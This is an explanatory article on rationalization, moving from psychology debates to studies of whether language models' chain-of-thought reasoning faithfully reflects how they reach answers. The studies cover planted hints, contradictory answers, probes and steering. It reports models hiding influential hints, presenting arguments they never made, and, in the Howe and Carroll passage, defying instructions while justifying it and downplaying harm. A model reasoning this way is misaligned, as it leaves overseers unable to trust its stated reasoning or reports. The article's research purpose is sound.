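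Other commentators thought rationalization more often makes people repeat their mistakes. Jason D'Cruz imagined a scientist whose colleagues warn her that her research program is unsound. She would rather be a misunderstood genius than an ordinary researcher with a lot of work to do, so she decides they can't follow her ideas. If she comes to believe this, she may persist until she ruins her career. Warren Tierney and Eric Uhlmann cited the hiring experiments in which people adjusted their criteria to favor a man. Those who did so discriminated more but considered themselves more objective.

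Cushman replied that researchers had gone looking for harmful examples, in effect accusing his critics of relying on filtered evidence. He argued that a chef's knife makes a fight worse but is still useful in a kitchen, and that nobody had checked whether people who rationalize their acts of charity become more generous. The complaint is fair, but he had no comparable collection of helpful cases.

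Tomer Ullman also objected that people explain their own behavior more kindly than the same behavior in others. A student who fails to study says that the material was boring, but thinks that a classmate who does the same is lazy. If people were only trying to extract accurate information from actions, it is hard to see why they would draw such different conclusions from the same action. Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that rationalization protects people's reputations. They pointed out that people are less likely to rationalize their actions in private, and that rationalizing often leaves people with less accurate beliefs, such as that a boring task was interesting. They also claimed that only humans rationalize, although Cushman had cited evidence that other primates also come to place more value on what they have chosen.

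In his reply, Cushman adopted Ullman's distinction between "self-serving" rationalization, which makes people look good, and "self-benefitting" rationalization, which extracts useful information. He admitted that using one name for both had needlessly set them against each other. He thought the same mental process might do both jobs, and said the key question was whether the useful kind really happens. The answer will probably depend on where the behavior came from. Cushman conceded that an instinct that protected people's ancestors may be a poor guide to modern life, and that a norm can help a community survive while treating some of its members unjustly.

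### Philosophers and other skilled arguers

Jonathan Ellis and Eric Schwitzgebel thought Cushman had missed the most typical kind of rationalization, which can also come before an action. In their example, a cashier at a newsstand gives Dana $20 in change instead of $1. She tells herself that a man who can't count change shouldn't be selling newspapers, and that he sold her a damp paper last week anyway. She keeps the money, though she would have thought it plainly wrong if she had seen someone else do the same.

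Dana's reasons are bad even though they came before the act and may have helped to cause it, since she might have returned the money if she hadn't found an excuse. Ellis and Schwitzgebel's definition of rationalization explains what went wrong. Self-interest, or something else with little bearing on whether a conclusion is true, leads a person to favor that conclusion. That influence then distorts her search for a justification, and she accepts one that doesn't mention it.

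They first gave this definition in a 2017 chapter on moral and philosophical thought, where they argued that professional philosophers probably rationalize too. For example, a philosopher who enjoys meat and is writing about whether it is wrong to eat it may examine the arguments against eating meat more severely than the arguments in favor, and her training will help her find faults that other people would miss. An engineer who talks himself into a bad design may see his bridge crack, but no comparable event will show the philosopher that she was wrong. Her skill makes her arguments better than Dana's, but it also lets her defend a wider range of conclusions, so a reader learns less from her having found a good argument for this one.

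Ellis and Schwitzgebel worry most about how rationalization affects discussion. When people state the real basis for a belief, others can change their minds by showing that it is false or doesn't support the conclusion. But someone who is rationalizing just looks for another reason when the first is refuted, and the real basis for her belief stays hidden.

A person who moves to a new reason is not always rationalizing, because she may have had several from the start. One way to tell is to ask her, before the argument begins, to list her reasons and say which ones her view depends on. If the philosopher names animals' lack of self-awareness as essential and keeps her view after learning that some animals recognize themselves in mirrors, she should either explain why that evidence doesn't count or admit that her view never depended on that reason. Her new arguments may still be sound, and other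 people can judge them on their merits, but those people should also ask her opponents what she left out.

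## Do language models settle on an answer before writing their reasoning?

A language model writes its chain of thought before its answer, but *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) points out that this order does not show that the reasoning caused the answer. The model may have a pre-committed answer, one that its internal state already favors when it starts to write. Researchers look for such answers by changing the question and comparing the replies, and by examining the model's internal state.

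### Cues that models follow but do not mention

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues planted cues in models' prompts. For example, they showed a model several solved multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always option A, then gave it a new question. The cue made models more likely to choose A, but their explanations discussed the content of the question and hardly ever mentioned the pattern. The students in Nisbett and Wilson's word-pair experiment likewise didn't mention the cues that had influenced them.

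Developers have since trained "reasoning models", which write at length before they answer. The training is mainly reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a reward. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, added hints to problems for two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. When the models used a hint, their reasoning mentioned it on average 25 percent of the time for Claude and 39 percent for R1. Anthropic commented that there is no specific reason why written reasoning must accurately reflect the real process.

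Researchers usually infer that a model used a hint if it switches to the hinted answer when the hint is added. But models sometimes answer the same question differently on a second attempt, so a few of these switches would have happened anyway. This matters most when the hint is correct, because the model may have solved the problem the second time without using the hint.

Failing to mention a hint also doesn't prove that the model settled on its answer before writing its reasoning. The hint may have influenced each step as the model wrote it, as in motivated reasoning about a question that is still open. The written reasoning might then have helped to produce the answer, even though it left out an important cause.

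### The same answer to opposite questions

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for similar behavior without planting cues. They wrote 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions comparing, for example, the lengths of books, the release dates of films and the locations of towns. Each pair reversed the same comparison, as in "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" The model had to answer each question separately, ten times, reasoning step by step before each answer. A model that answers yes to both questions, or no to both, must be wrong about one of them.

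In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked to compare the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, it reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it could have used the same facts to answer yes, but it wrote that "south of" means little for places on different continents and answered no again. Across 200 attempts at each question, it answered no to the first 99 percent of the time and to the second 63 percent of the time.

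One contradictory pair of answers could be an accident, so Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. The model had to be right at least 50 percentage points more often on one question than on the other. It also had to lean toward yes or no by at least 5 points across all questions of that type, such as those asking which of two books is shorter. Finally, its errors on the pair had to match that lean.

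GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49 percent of pairs, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku at 7.42 percent and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 6.54 percent. The lowest was 0.04 percent, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small allowance for extended thinking. The companies that made these models have all since released newer ones, so the rates describe an earlier generation.

Earlier versions of the research gave much higher figures. Arcuschin and colleagues reported the rates in the first column below in an early abstract and those in the second column in the 2025 workshop version of *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. The last figure for Claude is for the model without extended thinking.

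| Model | Early abstract | 2025 workshop version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30.6% | 16.3% | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0.37% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 12.6% | 7.0% | 0.49% |

Much of the fall came from removing ambiguous questions. If a book has two editions of different lengths, for example, a model may have a defensible reason for giving answers that look contradictory. Arcuschin and colleagues inspected samples of the questions in five rounds and tightened their filter each time. They say this lowered the rates across models from 3.2–19.6 percent to 0.04–13.5 percent.

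One of the researchers checked 300 pairs that had passed the filter and judged about 2 percent of them ambiguous. Nine of the 16 model versions had unfaithfulness rates below 2 percent, so the remaining ambiguity could explain many of their contradictions, but it cannot explain most of GPT-4o-mini's. That model still had a rate of 9.06 percent on a new set of location questions designed to avoid one source of confusion. These questions compared how far north two places were only if they had nearly the same longitude, and how far east only if they had nearly the same latitude.

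The models' stated reasons for their contradictory answers differed in two main ways. Sometimes the facts changed, as when a model gave the same film different release dates in its two replies. Sometimes the facts stayed the same and the argument changed, as in Gemini's replies about the salt flat. The difference matters because a change in wording might affect which facts a model recalls. If it recalls a wrong date and reasons correctly from it, the reasoning may have produced the answer. For the typical model with enough unfaithful pairs to analyze, 18 percent of those pairs involved a changed argument without changed facts, and about half involved changed facts alone. Faulty recall could explain the pairs where only the facts changed, but not those where only the argument did.

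More room to reason did not always help. When the researchers raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking allowance from 1,024 tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) to 64,000, its rate of contradictions rose from 0.04 to 0.25 percent, which is still very low. With the smaller allowance, it declined to choose at least once on 27 percent of the questions, usually for lack of information. With the larger one, it did so on only 6.5 percent, and it sometimes made up grounds for a yes or a no instead.

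Even a correct answer can come with reasoning that doesn't support it. Arcuschin and colleagues gave models problems from the Putnam competition, a difficult mathematics exam for undergraduates. One problem was to find the positive whole numbers *n* for which the equation 2*aⁿ* + 3*bⁿ* = 4*cⁿ* has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single example with *n* = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every *n* from 2 upward, and gave the right answer, *n* = 1. The model presented an argument it never made as the basis for its conclusion, though the example doesn't reveal when it reached that conclusion.

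### Reading an answer before the reasoning starts

A language model represents each token of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates in a series of layers. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a particular kind of information in these numbers. If a probe can predict the model's answer from activations recorded before the model writes any reasoning, those activations must contain some information about the answer.

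Arcuschin and colleagues looked for the source of the contradictory answers in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B by training probes on its activations from before it began to reason. The probes predicted how often the model would say yes to each type of question. The best one accounted for about two-thirds of the variation between types, including types left out of its training. This figure is probably somewhat generous, because the researchers picked the best probe from many that read different layers and positions. It also describes the model's overall tendency to say yes to a type of question, not its answer to any particular question.

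Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, predicted individual answers. They used five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families and four kinds of two-choice question. One kind asked whether a sentence contained an anachronism, such as a soldier at Iwo Jima speaking into an iPhone. They trained each probe as follows:

1. They gave a model 500 questions, each ending with "Let's think step by step:", and recorded its activations at the final colon.
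2. They let the model write its reasoning and answer, then sorted the recorded activations by whether the final answer was yes or no.
3. They averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other. The result, **w** = mean(yes) − mean(no), is a direction that runs from typical "no" activations toward typical "yes" activations.
4. For 500 new questions, they measured how closely the activations at the colon pointed in that direction.

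They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random question the model later answered "yes" above a random question it later answered "no". Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Task | AUC across the five models | Gemma 2 9B accuracy without reasoning | Gemma 2 9B accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 87.4% | 87.8% |
| Judging social behavior | 0.993–0.998 | 89.8% | 88.6% |
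| Judging statements about sports | 0.808–0.961 | 77.8% | 89.0% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 65.4% | 89.6% |

The probes did best on the tasks where Gemma 2 9B gained least from writing out its reasoning. They did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning raised the model's accuracy by 24 points. We would expect this if the model could recognize an anachronism immediately but needed to write out its reasoning to work out the order of books on a shelf.

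The probe for Gemma 2 9B must have picked up something about the mistakes the model was going to make, as well as which answers were correct. The model got about one in eight anachronism questions wrong, yet the probe scored 0.999 at predicting its answers. A probe that tracked only the correct answers could not have scored so high.

### Changing the answer from inside

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use to produce its answer. To test whether the model used what the probe found, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of **w** to the model's activations while it wrote, a technique called steering. A positive multiple pushed the model toward yes and a negative one toward no. They tried this on questions the model had originally answered correctly, so a successful push produced a wrong answer.

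As a control, the researchers also pushed the activations equally far in random directions at right angles to **w**, because any large disturbance might make a model answer at random, which would change about half its answers to yes-or-no questions. Steering along **w** changed more answers than the random pushes did, especially in the larger models.

The reasoning for the changed answers went wrong in several ways. One model had correctly judged a statement about Lionel Messi, but when steered toward yes, it wrote that he is a basketball player and used this to justify the wrong answer. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation, though the model was misstating a fact about Messi rather than misdescribing its own thinking. In other cases, the facts stayed correct but the conclusion didn't follow. One model worked out that a sports car was older than both a jeep and a wagon, then accepted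 the statement that the sports car was the newest.

Cox and colleagues argue that the false claims about people like Messi show that the models could still reason, since a model has to choose a false premise that fits the answer. But in a random sample of 200 changed answers, another language model acting as judge classified only 47 as having false premises that supported the answer. It classified 40 as having true premises and an unsupported conclusion, and 108 as having both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow, which looks more like general confusion. When the judge classified the same answers again, it gave the same classification only 81.5 percent of the time.

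The steering also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may sometimes have changed the choice of "yes" or "no" directly. That could explain why a model wrote sound reasoning and then contradicted it. Researchers could test this by stopping the steering just before the model states its answer. The existing results show that a direction found before the reasoning can influence the answer, but not that an early decision normally controls it.

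### Easy questions and hard ones

Those models were small and had not been trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. It compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer partway through its reasoning. The first was a probe that read the model's activations up to that point. The second, "forced answering", cut the reasoning short and made the model choose an answer immediately. In the third, a separate language model read only the text so far and reported which answer the reasoning had reached, if any.

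The questions came from two multiple-choice tests. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recalling facts, while GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level problems in biology, chemistry and physics. On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering predicted the final answer well from the beginning, long before the text revealed it. On GPQA-Diamond, their accuracy started much lower and rose gradually as the model wrote.

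In one recall question, DeepSeek-R1 had to choose the meaning of "New World Order" from four options. The probe's confidence in option B was over 90 percent as soon as the question ended. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and it went through all four options three times while the probe's reading did not change.

Boppana and colleagues compared the tests by measuring the difference in how fast the accuracy of the probe and of the text reader changed as the reasoning went on. The difference is near zero if both improve at the same rate, and large if the probe is accurate from the start and the text reader gradually catches up.

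| Model | Recall questions (MMLU-Redux) | Science problems (GPQA-Diamond) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

On the hard problems, the gap almost vanished for DeepSeek-R1 but fell only by about half for GPT-OSS. How hard a question is also depends on the model. In a family of smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1, the smallest started near chance on the recall questions, and its answer became predictable mostly in the second half of its reasoning.

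A model may write out all four options because its training rewarded that style, whether or not it needs to consider them. The results can therefore be explained without assuming, as the word "theater" suggests, that the model is putting on a show for someone.

Boppana and colleagues also examined remarks in which a model backtracks, reconsiders or expresses a sudden realization, which could easily be for show. They found 0.045 such remarks per step in ordinary responses to recall questions and 0.020 in the responses where the probe stayed above 90 percent confidence throughout. They concluded that these remarks reflect real uncertainty. The difference partly supports this, but the confident responses still contained such remarks at almost half the usual rate, and the remarks did not consistently come just before or after a shift in the probe's reading.

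### When the hinted answer has not yet appeared

Probes can also help with the hint experiments, where the written reasoning often omits the cause of an answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave three small models multiple-choice questions with and without hints. They called a response "motivated" if the model chose the hinted option only when it saw the hint, "aligned" if it chose that option either way, and "resistant" if it kept a different answer. They trained probes to recognize motivated responses, using only cases where the reasoning did not mention the hint.

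A remark that an expert had indicated the answer influenced the models substantially, and a label marking the correct choice in the question's formatting influenced them less. The most effective hint was a made-up earlier reply in which the model gave the answer, followed by a request to explain its reasoning. This resembles the choice blindness experiments, in which people defended choices they had not made.

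A probe applied to the model's activations before the reasoning began detected motivated responses about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small language model, did after reading all the reasoning. A probe applied after the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano. A more capable reader might narrow that difference, but the activations evidently contained useful signs of motivated reasoning that were hard to find in the text.

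The early probe may have detected that a model was likely to follow a hint, not that it had already decided to. Someone who knows that an undecided voter trusts her brother can predict, before she makes up her mind, that she will follow his advice. Similarly, a model that is unsure of the answer may be easier to influence, and its activations may show that uncertainty.

Models could also retain information about a hint without following it. At the end of the reasoning, Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes identified the hinted option from the activations of two of the three models with at least 86 percent accuracy, even when the model had chosen another option. Accuracy was high at the start of the reasoning, fell to near chance in the middle and rose again near the end. The models may have returned to the hint before answering, but the pattern alone doesn't show whether or how they used it.

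Tracing a model's internal computation can provide more direct evidence. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). In one case, a user asked the model to check a calculation that involved multiplying the cosine of a large number by 5, and mentioned having got 4. The model could not work out the cosine. It worked backward from the user's 4 to find that the cosine would have to be 0.8, then wrote 0.8 as though it had calculated the cosine directly.

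Lindsey and colleagues also traced how the model added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the approximate total while another found the last digit, and together they produced 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain themselves in a similar way, by giving a plausible account of how such things are done. The model's explanation misdescribed its computation, but the answer was right and the school method is a good reason to accept it. These are single examples, so they show that a model can reason backward from a hint or misdescribe its own method, but not how often this happens.

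### How training can teach the habit

Some training methods use reasoning that a model wrote after it was shown the answer. Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced one such method, STaR, in 2022. When a model fails to solve a problem, they give it the correct answer and have it write reasoning that leads there, a step they call "rationalization". They then train the model on this reasoning as though it had never seen the answer. This can be useful, because a sound solution is worth learning however the model found it. But it also gives the model examples of reasoning that appears to work out an answer but was written to reach one it had already been given.

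Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. Developers often train models on problems whose answers a program can check, and reward correct final answers. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that this gives a model no incentive to make each step valid or to disclose what influenced its answer. Boppana and colleagues add that it does little to discourage text that is too long or that hides an early conclusion. A model that reaches the correct answer immediately gets the same reward whether it writes that answer at once or goes through every alternative first.

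Post hoc reasoning may help a model answer correctly. Cox and colleagues imagine a model that is confident of its answer but makes a mistake in its written reasoning. If its first answer is usually right, it will do better by returning to that answer than by continuing from the mistake. The same tendency causes errors when the first answer is wrong, because the model may disregard sound reasoning against it.

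In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025), Nikolaus Howe and Micah Carroll used reinforcement learning to train models toward certain behavior, then gave them instructions that forbade it. The models often continued the behavior, wrote plausible-sounding justifications for breaking the instructions, and played down the possible harm. Suppose a model was rewarded in training for agreeing with users and is then told to correct their mistakes. It may keep agreeing and argue that this is kinder, even though the reward explains the behavior.

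Training a model to please people is probably not the only source of these contradictions. In Arcuschin and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 70B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, was unfaithful on 3.25 percent of pairs, compared with 2.09 percent for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which had. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers showed the first model five sample answers written by the second, and it may have copied some habits from them.

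Training can also reduce post hoc rationalization. Arcuschin and colleagues describe a method by Chua and colleagues that trains a model to respond consistently with and without a biasing cue. Training on one kind of bias also reduced the effects of eight others. Another method, verbalization fine-tuning, trains models to state what influenced their answers. It reduced undetected unfaithfulness from 88 to 6 percent in the study that introduced it. The first method should improve answers because the model learns to ignore misleading hints. A model trained with the second may still follow a hint to a wrong answer, but disclosing the hint gives readers a chance to notice.

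### A first answer can still change

A probe can accurately predict a model's answer before the model writes its reasoning, even if that reasoning could still change the answer. For comparison, suppose a doctor suspects appendicitis within seconds of meeting a patient, then orders a scan. If her first impressions are usually right, someone who knew them could predict most of her final diagnoses. She would still change her mind if the scan showed a healthy appendix.

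When Cox and colleagues replaced the models' reasoning with an ellipsis, the answer changed in at most 20 percent of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they substituted misleading reasoning on the anachronism questions, whose answers the probes had predicted almost perfectly, the answer changed in 52 to 78 percent of cases, depending on the model. This is evidence that the models didn't need the written reasoning to reach an answer, but would often abandon that answer if the reasoning supported a different one. Cox and colleagues describe such an answer as "held defeasibly".

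A model can also revise an answer during its reasoning. Boppana and colleagues describe a question about the output of a line of code in Python 3. DeepSeek-R1 at first favored the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90 percent after the model had considered the options. At the 38th step, the model identified the difference between the two versions, and both its written answer and the probe's reading changed to the correct option. Stopping the reasoning at 90 percent confidence would have produced the wrong answer.

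Such reversals were uncommon on the recall questions. When Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached 95 percent confidence and used the probe's answer, they cut token use by 80 percent and kept 97 percent of the model's original accuracy. So most of the reasoning text on those questions did little to improve the answers, although it occasionally led the model to correct a mistake.

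Reasoning written after a model has settled on an answer may still be a faithful account of how it got there. The doctor who diagnosed appendicitis at a glance could write down the signs she had noticed, and those might be what led her to the diagnosis. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* makes the same point about models. Reasoning written before the model settles on an answer can also be unfaithful, for example if it leaves out a hint that influenced it.

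Models trained to reason with reinforcement learning may be less bound to their first answers. Cox and colleagues repeated their experiments on one such model, GPT-OSS 20B. Their probes predicted its answers well only on the anachronism questions. Even on those, steering changed barely more answers than a push in a random direction. They suggest that this model's answers depend more on the reasoning it writes, but acknowledge that their steering method may be too weak to control a reasoning model.

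## When does a model's written reasoning determine its answer?

Researchers alter a model's written reasoning to test whether different reasoning would have led to a different answer, which probes cannot show. A written step is load-bearing if altering it changes the final answer in the way the altered content implies. A step is decorative if the answer stays the same whatever the step contains, though the step may still be a good reason for the answer.

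### Why some problems need written steps

Suppose a prompt contains a long list of invented facts, including these four:

- The teacher of Blick is Torvan.
- The neighbor of Torvan is Mepsa.
- The doctor of Mepsa is Quill.
- The landlord of Quill is Drannet.

The model has to name the landlord of the doctor of the neighbor of Blick's teacher. It can't have memorized the answer, and it has to identify the teacher, Torvan, before it can look up Torvan's neighbor.

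A model runs through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Suppose it has 36 layers and each lookup takes ten. It can complete three lookups in one pass, but this question needs four, so it could only answer immediately by luck. If it first writes "Blick's teacher is Torvan", it can read that name back and begin the next lookup at the first layer. By writing down each result, it eventually reaches Drannet. If someone changes "Torvan" to another name on the list, the model should look up that person's neighbor instead and end with a different landlord.

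A model doesn't need written reasoning to name the capital of France. It can retrieve "Paris" in one pass, then write that the French government sits there and that Lyon and Marseille are merely large cities. Those are good reasons, but the model would have answered "Paris" without them. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same contrast with human arithmetic. Most people remember 4 + 7 and write out steps only if asked, whereas a person adding 204 and 597 on paper uses each step to get to the next.

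This argument shows only that the model must write something useful. The text may still contain passages the model doesn't need, or leave out a hint that influenced it. A problem that one model can solve only in writing may be easy for another with more layers.

### Cutting the reasoning short

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Tamera Lanham and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known tests of whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer when its reasoning is cut short, it didn't need the rest.

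Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, applied the idea to eight models and five sets of multiple-choice questions. Most questions tested common sense or analysis, where written reasoning usually improves accuracy very little. After each reasoning step, the researchers asked the model for an answer and recorded the probability it gave to the option it would finally choose.

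Distilled models, which developers train to imitate the written solutions of a stronger reasoning model, changed their first answer on 65 percent of questions. The rate was 25 percent for models trained to follow instructions and 24 percent for models trained by reinforcement learning to reason. The distilled models also started out less certain, and they often corrected a wrong first answer.

A model that keeps its first answer may still have considered others, so Lewis-Lim and colleagues also looked at how its confidence changed during its reasoning. In the instruction-trained models, confidence usually stayed flat, except on hard questions such as graduate-level science problems. In the distilled models, it often jumped near the end, frequently at the last step. The researchers took this as a sign that the model needed the whole chain. But the last step may simply state the answer, and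 writing "so it must be B" would itself raise the model's confidence in B.

They then added misleading cues, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored a randomly chosen option. In two of the distilled models, reasoning that never acknowledged the cue often raised the model's confidence in the cued answer as it went along. This text helped produce the answer but left out an important cause. The models trained by reinforcement learning tended instead to be confident in the cued answer from the start and to stay so, even when they wrote that they had relied on the cue. Testing whether the text influences the answer therefore cannot settle whether the text is faithful.

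### Inserting an error

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested whether models rely on their reasoning more when a task is hard for them. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in several steps, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. Some errors were changed numbers. Others were confident claims that a wrong option was correct or that the right one was incorrect.

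The table gives the percentage of continuations that ended in a wrong answer, with the model's ordinary accuracy in parentheses.

| Questions | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School math problems (GSM8K) | 3.9% (86.5%) | 12.4% (55.3%) | 5.1% (38.5%) |
| Knowledge in many subjects (MMLU) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 2.7% (52.4%) |
| Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 40.9% (57.9%) | 65.5% (40.1%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

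Inserted errors misled Gemma and Llama more often on the tasks they found harder. The distilled DeepSeek model did not follow this pattern closely. It had more difficulty with the math problems than Gemma had with any task, but inserted errors seldom misled it. Jia and Mu suggest that its training had taught it to check its own work, so difficulty is not the only influence on whether an error misleads a model.

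The first version of the experiment also had a flaw, because only the math problems contained altered numbers. When the researchers put verbal errors into the math problems instead, Gemma still went wrong only 6.5 percent of the time. In a hard arithmetic task, altered numbers misled it 64.5 percent of the time and verbal errors only 18.6 percent, so the kind of error can also matter a great deal.

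Jia and Mu report that difficulty accounts for 98.8 percent of the explained deviance. This is a share of only the variation that their statistical model could explain, so it does not mean that difficulty almost completely determines whether an error spreads. A comparison within the knowledge test is more convincing, because all 29 subjects used four-option questions and the same kinds of error. Gemma's rate of wrong answers ranged from 7.5 percent in high school psychology to 53.7 percent in "global facts".

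A wrong answer doesn't prove that the model followed the inserted error. On a hard question, the model may have only barely reached the right answer the first time, so any disturbance could have caused a mistake. But words from the inserted error reappeared more often in continuations that went wrong than in those that ignored it, so many of the mistakes probably came from the error. The automatic scoring also exaggerated the effect on the hardest test. In a random sample that two people checked by hand, Gemma followed the error in 24 percent of the hard reasoning cases, compared with 44 percent according to the automatic labels. The hand-checked figures for knowledge and math were 15 percent and zero, so the order stayed the same.

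Right answers are also ambiguous because a model may either ignore the error or repair it, for example by writing "wait, the problem says 3, not 7." Ignoring the error suggests that the step did not affect the answer, while repairing it suggests that the model was reading its own text carefully. Jia and Mu used another language model to tell these cases apart, but the share of continuations that it classed as ignoring the error ranged from 4.0 to 89.2 percent across four versions of its instructions.

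### Replacing a step inside the model

A stricter test is to predict which answer a change should produce. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, used lookup problems with invented names, like the one about Blick's teacher, that took two to six steps. They changed one fact in a second prompt so that the model wrote a different name at one step. They then copied the activations for that name into the original run, where the model had written the original name, and left the visible text unchanged. Because the prompt also contained facts about the new name, they could work out which answer it should lead to.

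In Qwen3-4B, the answer changed to the one the new step implied in 76.9 percent of cases, compared with only 11.3 percent when the same activations were put at a random place in the text. The answer therefore depended on most of the written steps, even by the demanding standard that it must change to a specific answer rather than to any other.

The usual test, which edits the written name and lets the model continue, gave a higher figure of 88.2 percent on the same problems. The two tests gave different results in 125 cases. In 111, only the edited text produced the predicted answer, and in 14, only the replaced activations did. The gap between the tests was 20.2 percentage points on two-step problems and 6.6 points on six-step ones. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing the text overstates how much models rely on their reasoning, especially on easy problems, because a model can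 reread the edited text and respond to the change.

Part of this gap may come from the replacement method, which changes activations in one layer but leaves the original name in the text and in earlier layers. When the researchers used the same method on the fact in the prompt, the answer changed as predicted only 83 percent of the time, even though the right answer depends on that fact. The method therefore probably also misses some of the answer's dependence on the written steps.

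Jia and Mu count any wrong answer, while the replacement test counts only one particular answer. This difference may explain why the smaller Qwen3-1.7B seems to contradict Jia and Mu. Its rate of predicted changes fell from 68.4 percent on two-step problems to 29.7 percent on six-step ones, so its written steps appeared to matter less as the problems became harder. But a weak model that accepts a new name at the first of six steps must still get five more lookups right to reach the predicted answer. If it gets each one right 90 percent of the time, it will reach that answer only 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵ = 0.59), even if it relies completely on its text.

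Such slips may not explain the whole decline, since at most 19 percent of step replacements produced an answer that was neither the original nor the predicted one. The small model may also have carried some of the information in places that the researchers did not alter. A model needs written steps for a hard problem, but a weak model may not use them consistently, so it is too simple to say that harder problems make a model's answer depend on its written reasoning.

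### Removing what the answer and the reasoning share

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, compared what happens inside a model when it answers directly and when it answers after reasoning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They treated each feature as a concept and looked for concepts that were active in both cases. They then removed those concepts while the model was answering directly, and measured the effect on its answer as

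Δp = P(answer) − P(answer with the shared concepts removed)

For example, if removing them lowered the probability of the model's answer from 0.9 to 0.3, Δp would be 0.6.

The experiment covered five models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, and four sets of questions in math, logic and science. Removing the shared concepts lowered the probability of the answer far more than removing the same number of other active concepts, which had almost no effect. But the amount of overlap between the two sets of concepts only weakly predicted how large the effect of removing the shared ones would be. When the overlap was above the median, the effect was also above the median 54 percent of the time, compared with an expected 50 percent if the two were unrelated.

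Wang and colleagues reasonably treat a Δp near zero as a possible sign of post hoc rationalization. They also treat a large Δp as evidence of faithful reasoning, but a large value does not rule out rationalization. They removed the concepts while the model was answering without written reasoning, and they used only questions that it answered the same way with and without that reasoning. A model could use the same concepts to produce an answer directly and then to write a justification for it. The test can therefore show that the reasoning and the direct answer have a common basis, but not that the reasoning produced the answer.

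The common basis need not appear in the text either. On one logic question about Chinese folk art, Gemma 2 9B used a feature that the researchers' automatic labels linked to Chinese-to-English translation. The model's reasoning discussed the decline of folk art but did not mention translation.

### When the test changes what it measures

All these tests disturb the model, which may change how it works. Kang and colleagues studied this with GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model, and sums of two three-digit numbers. For 111 + 435, for example, the model writes "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546". If the researchers change the second "511" to "611", a model that relies on that number should write 641 next. GPT-OSS 20B used the changed number in this way only 21.1 percent of the time. The average across the five kinds of step they tested was 39.3 percent.

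This result is weak evidence that the steps mostly don't affect the answer, because the number 511 appears twice and the change made the two copies disagree. When the researchers changed both copies, the model wrote the matching new total every time. Similarly, changing one of the last two statements of the sum had no effect on the final answer, while changing both altered it in 99.2 percent of cases. The model relied on its text only when the text was consistent, and otherwise used something else.

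Kang and colleagues think the model then worked backward from the numbers in the question and what their sum had to be, and they regard this as a clear case of justification. They may be right, but a careful person who noticed two conflicting totals would also go back to the question.

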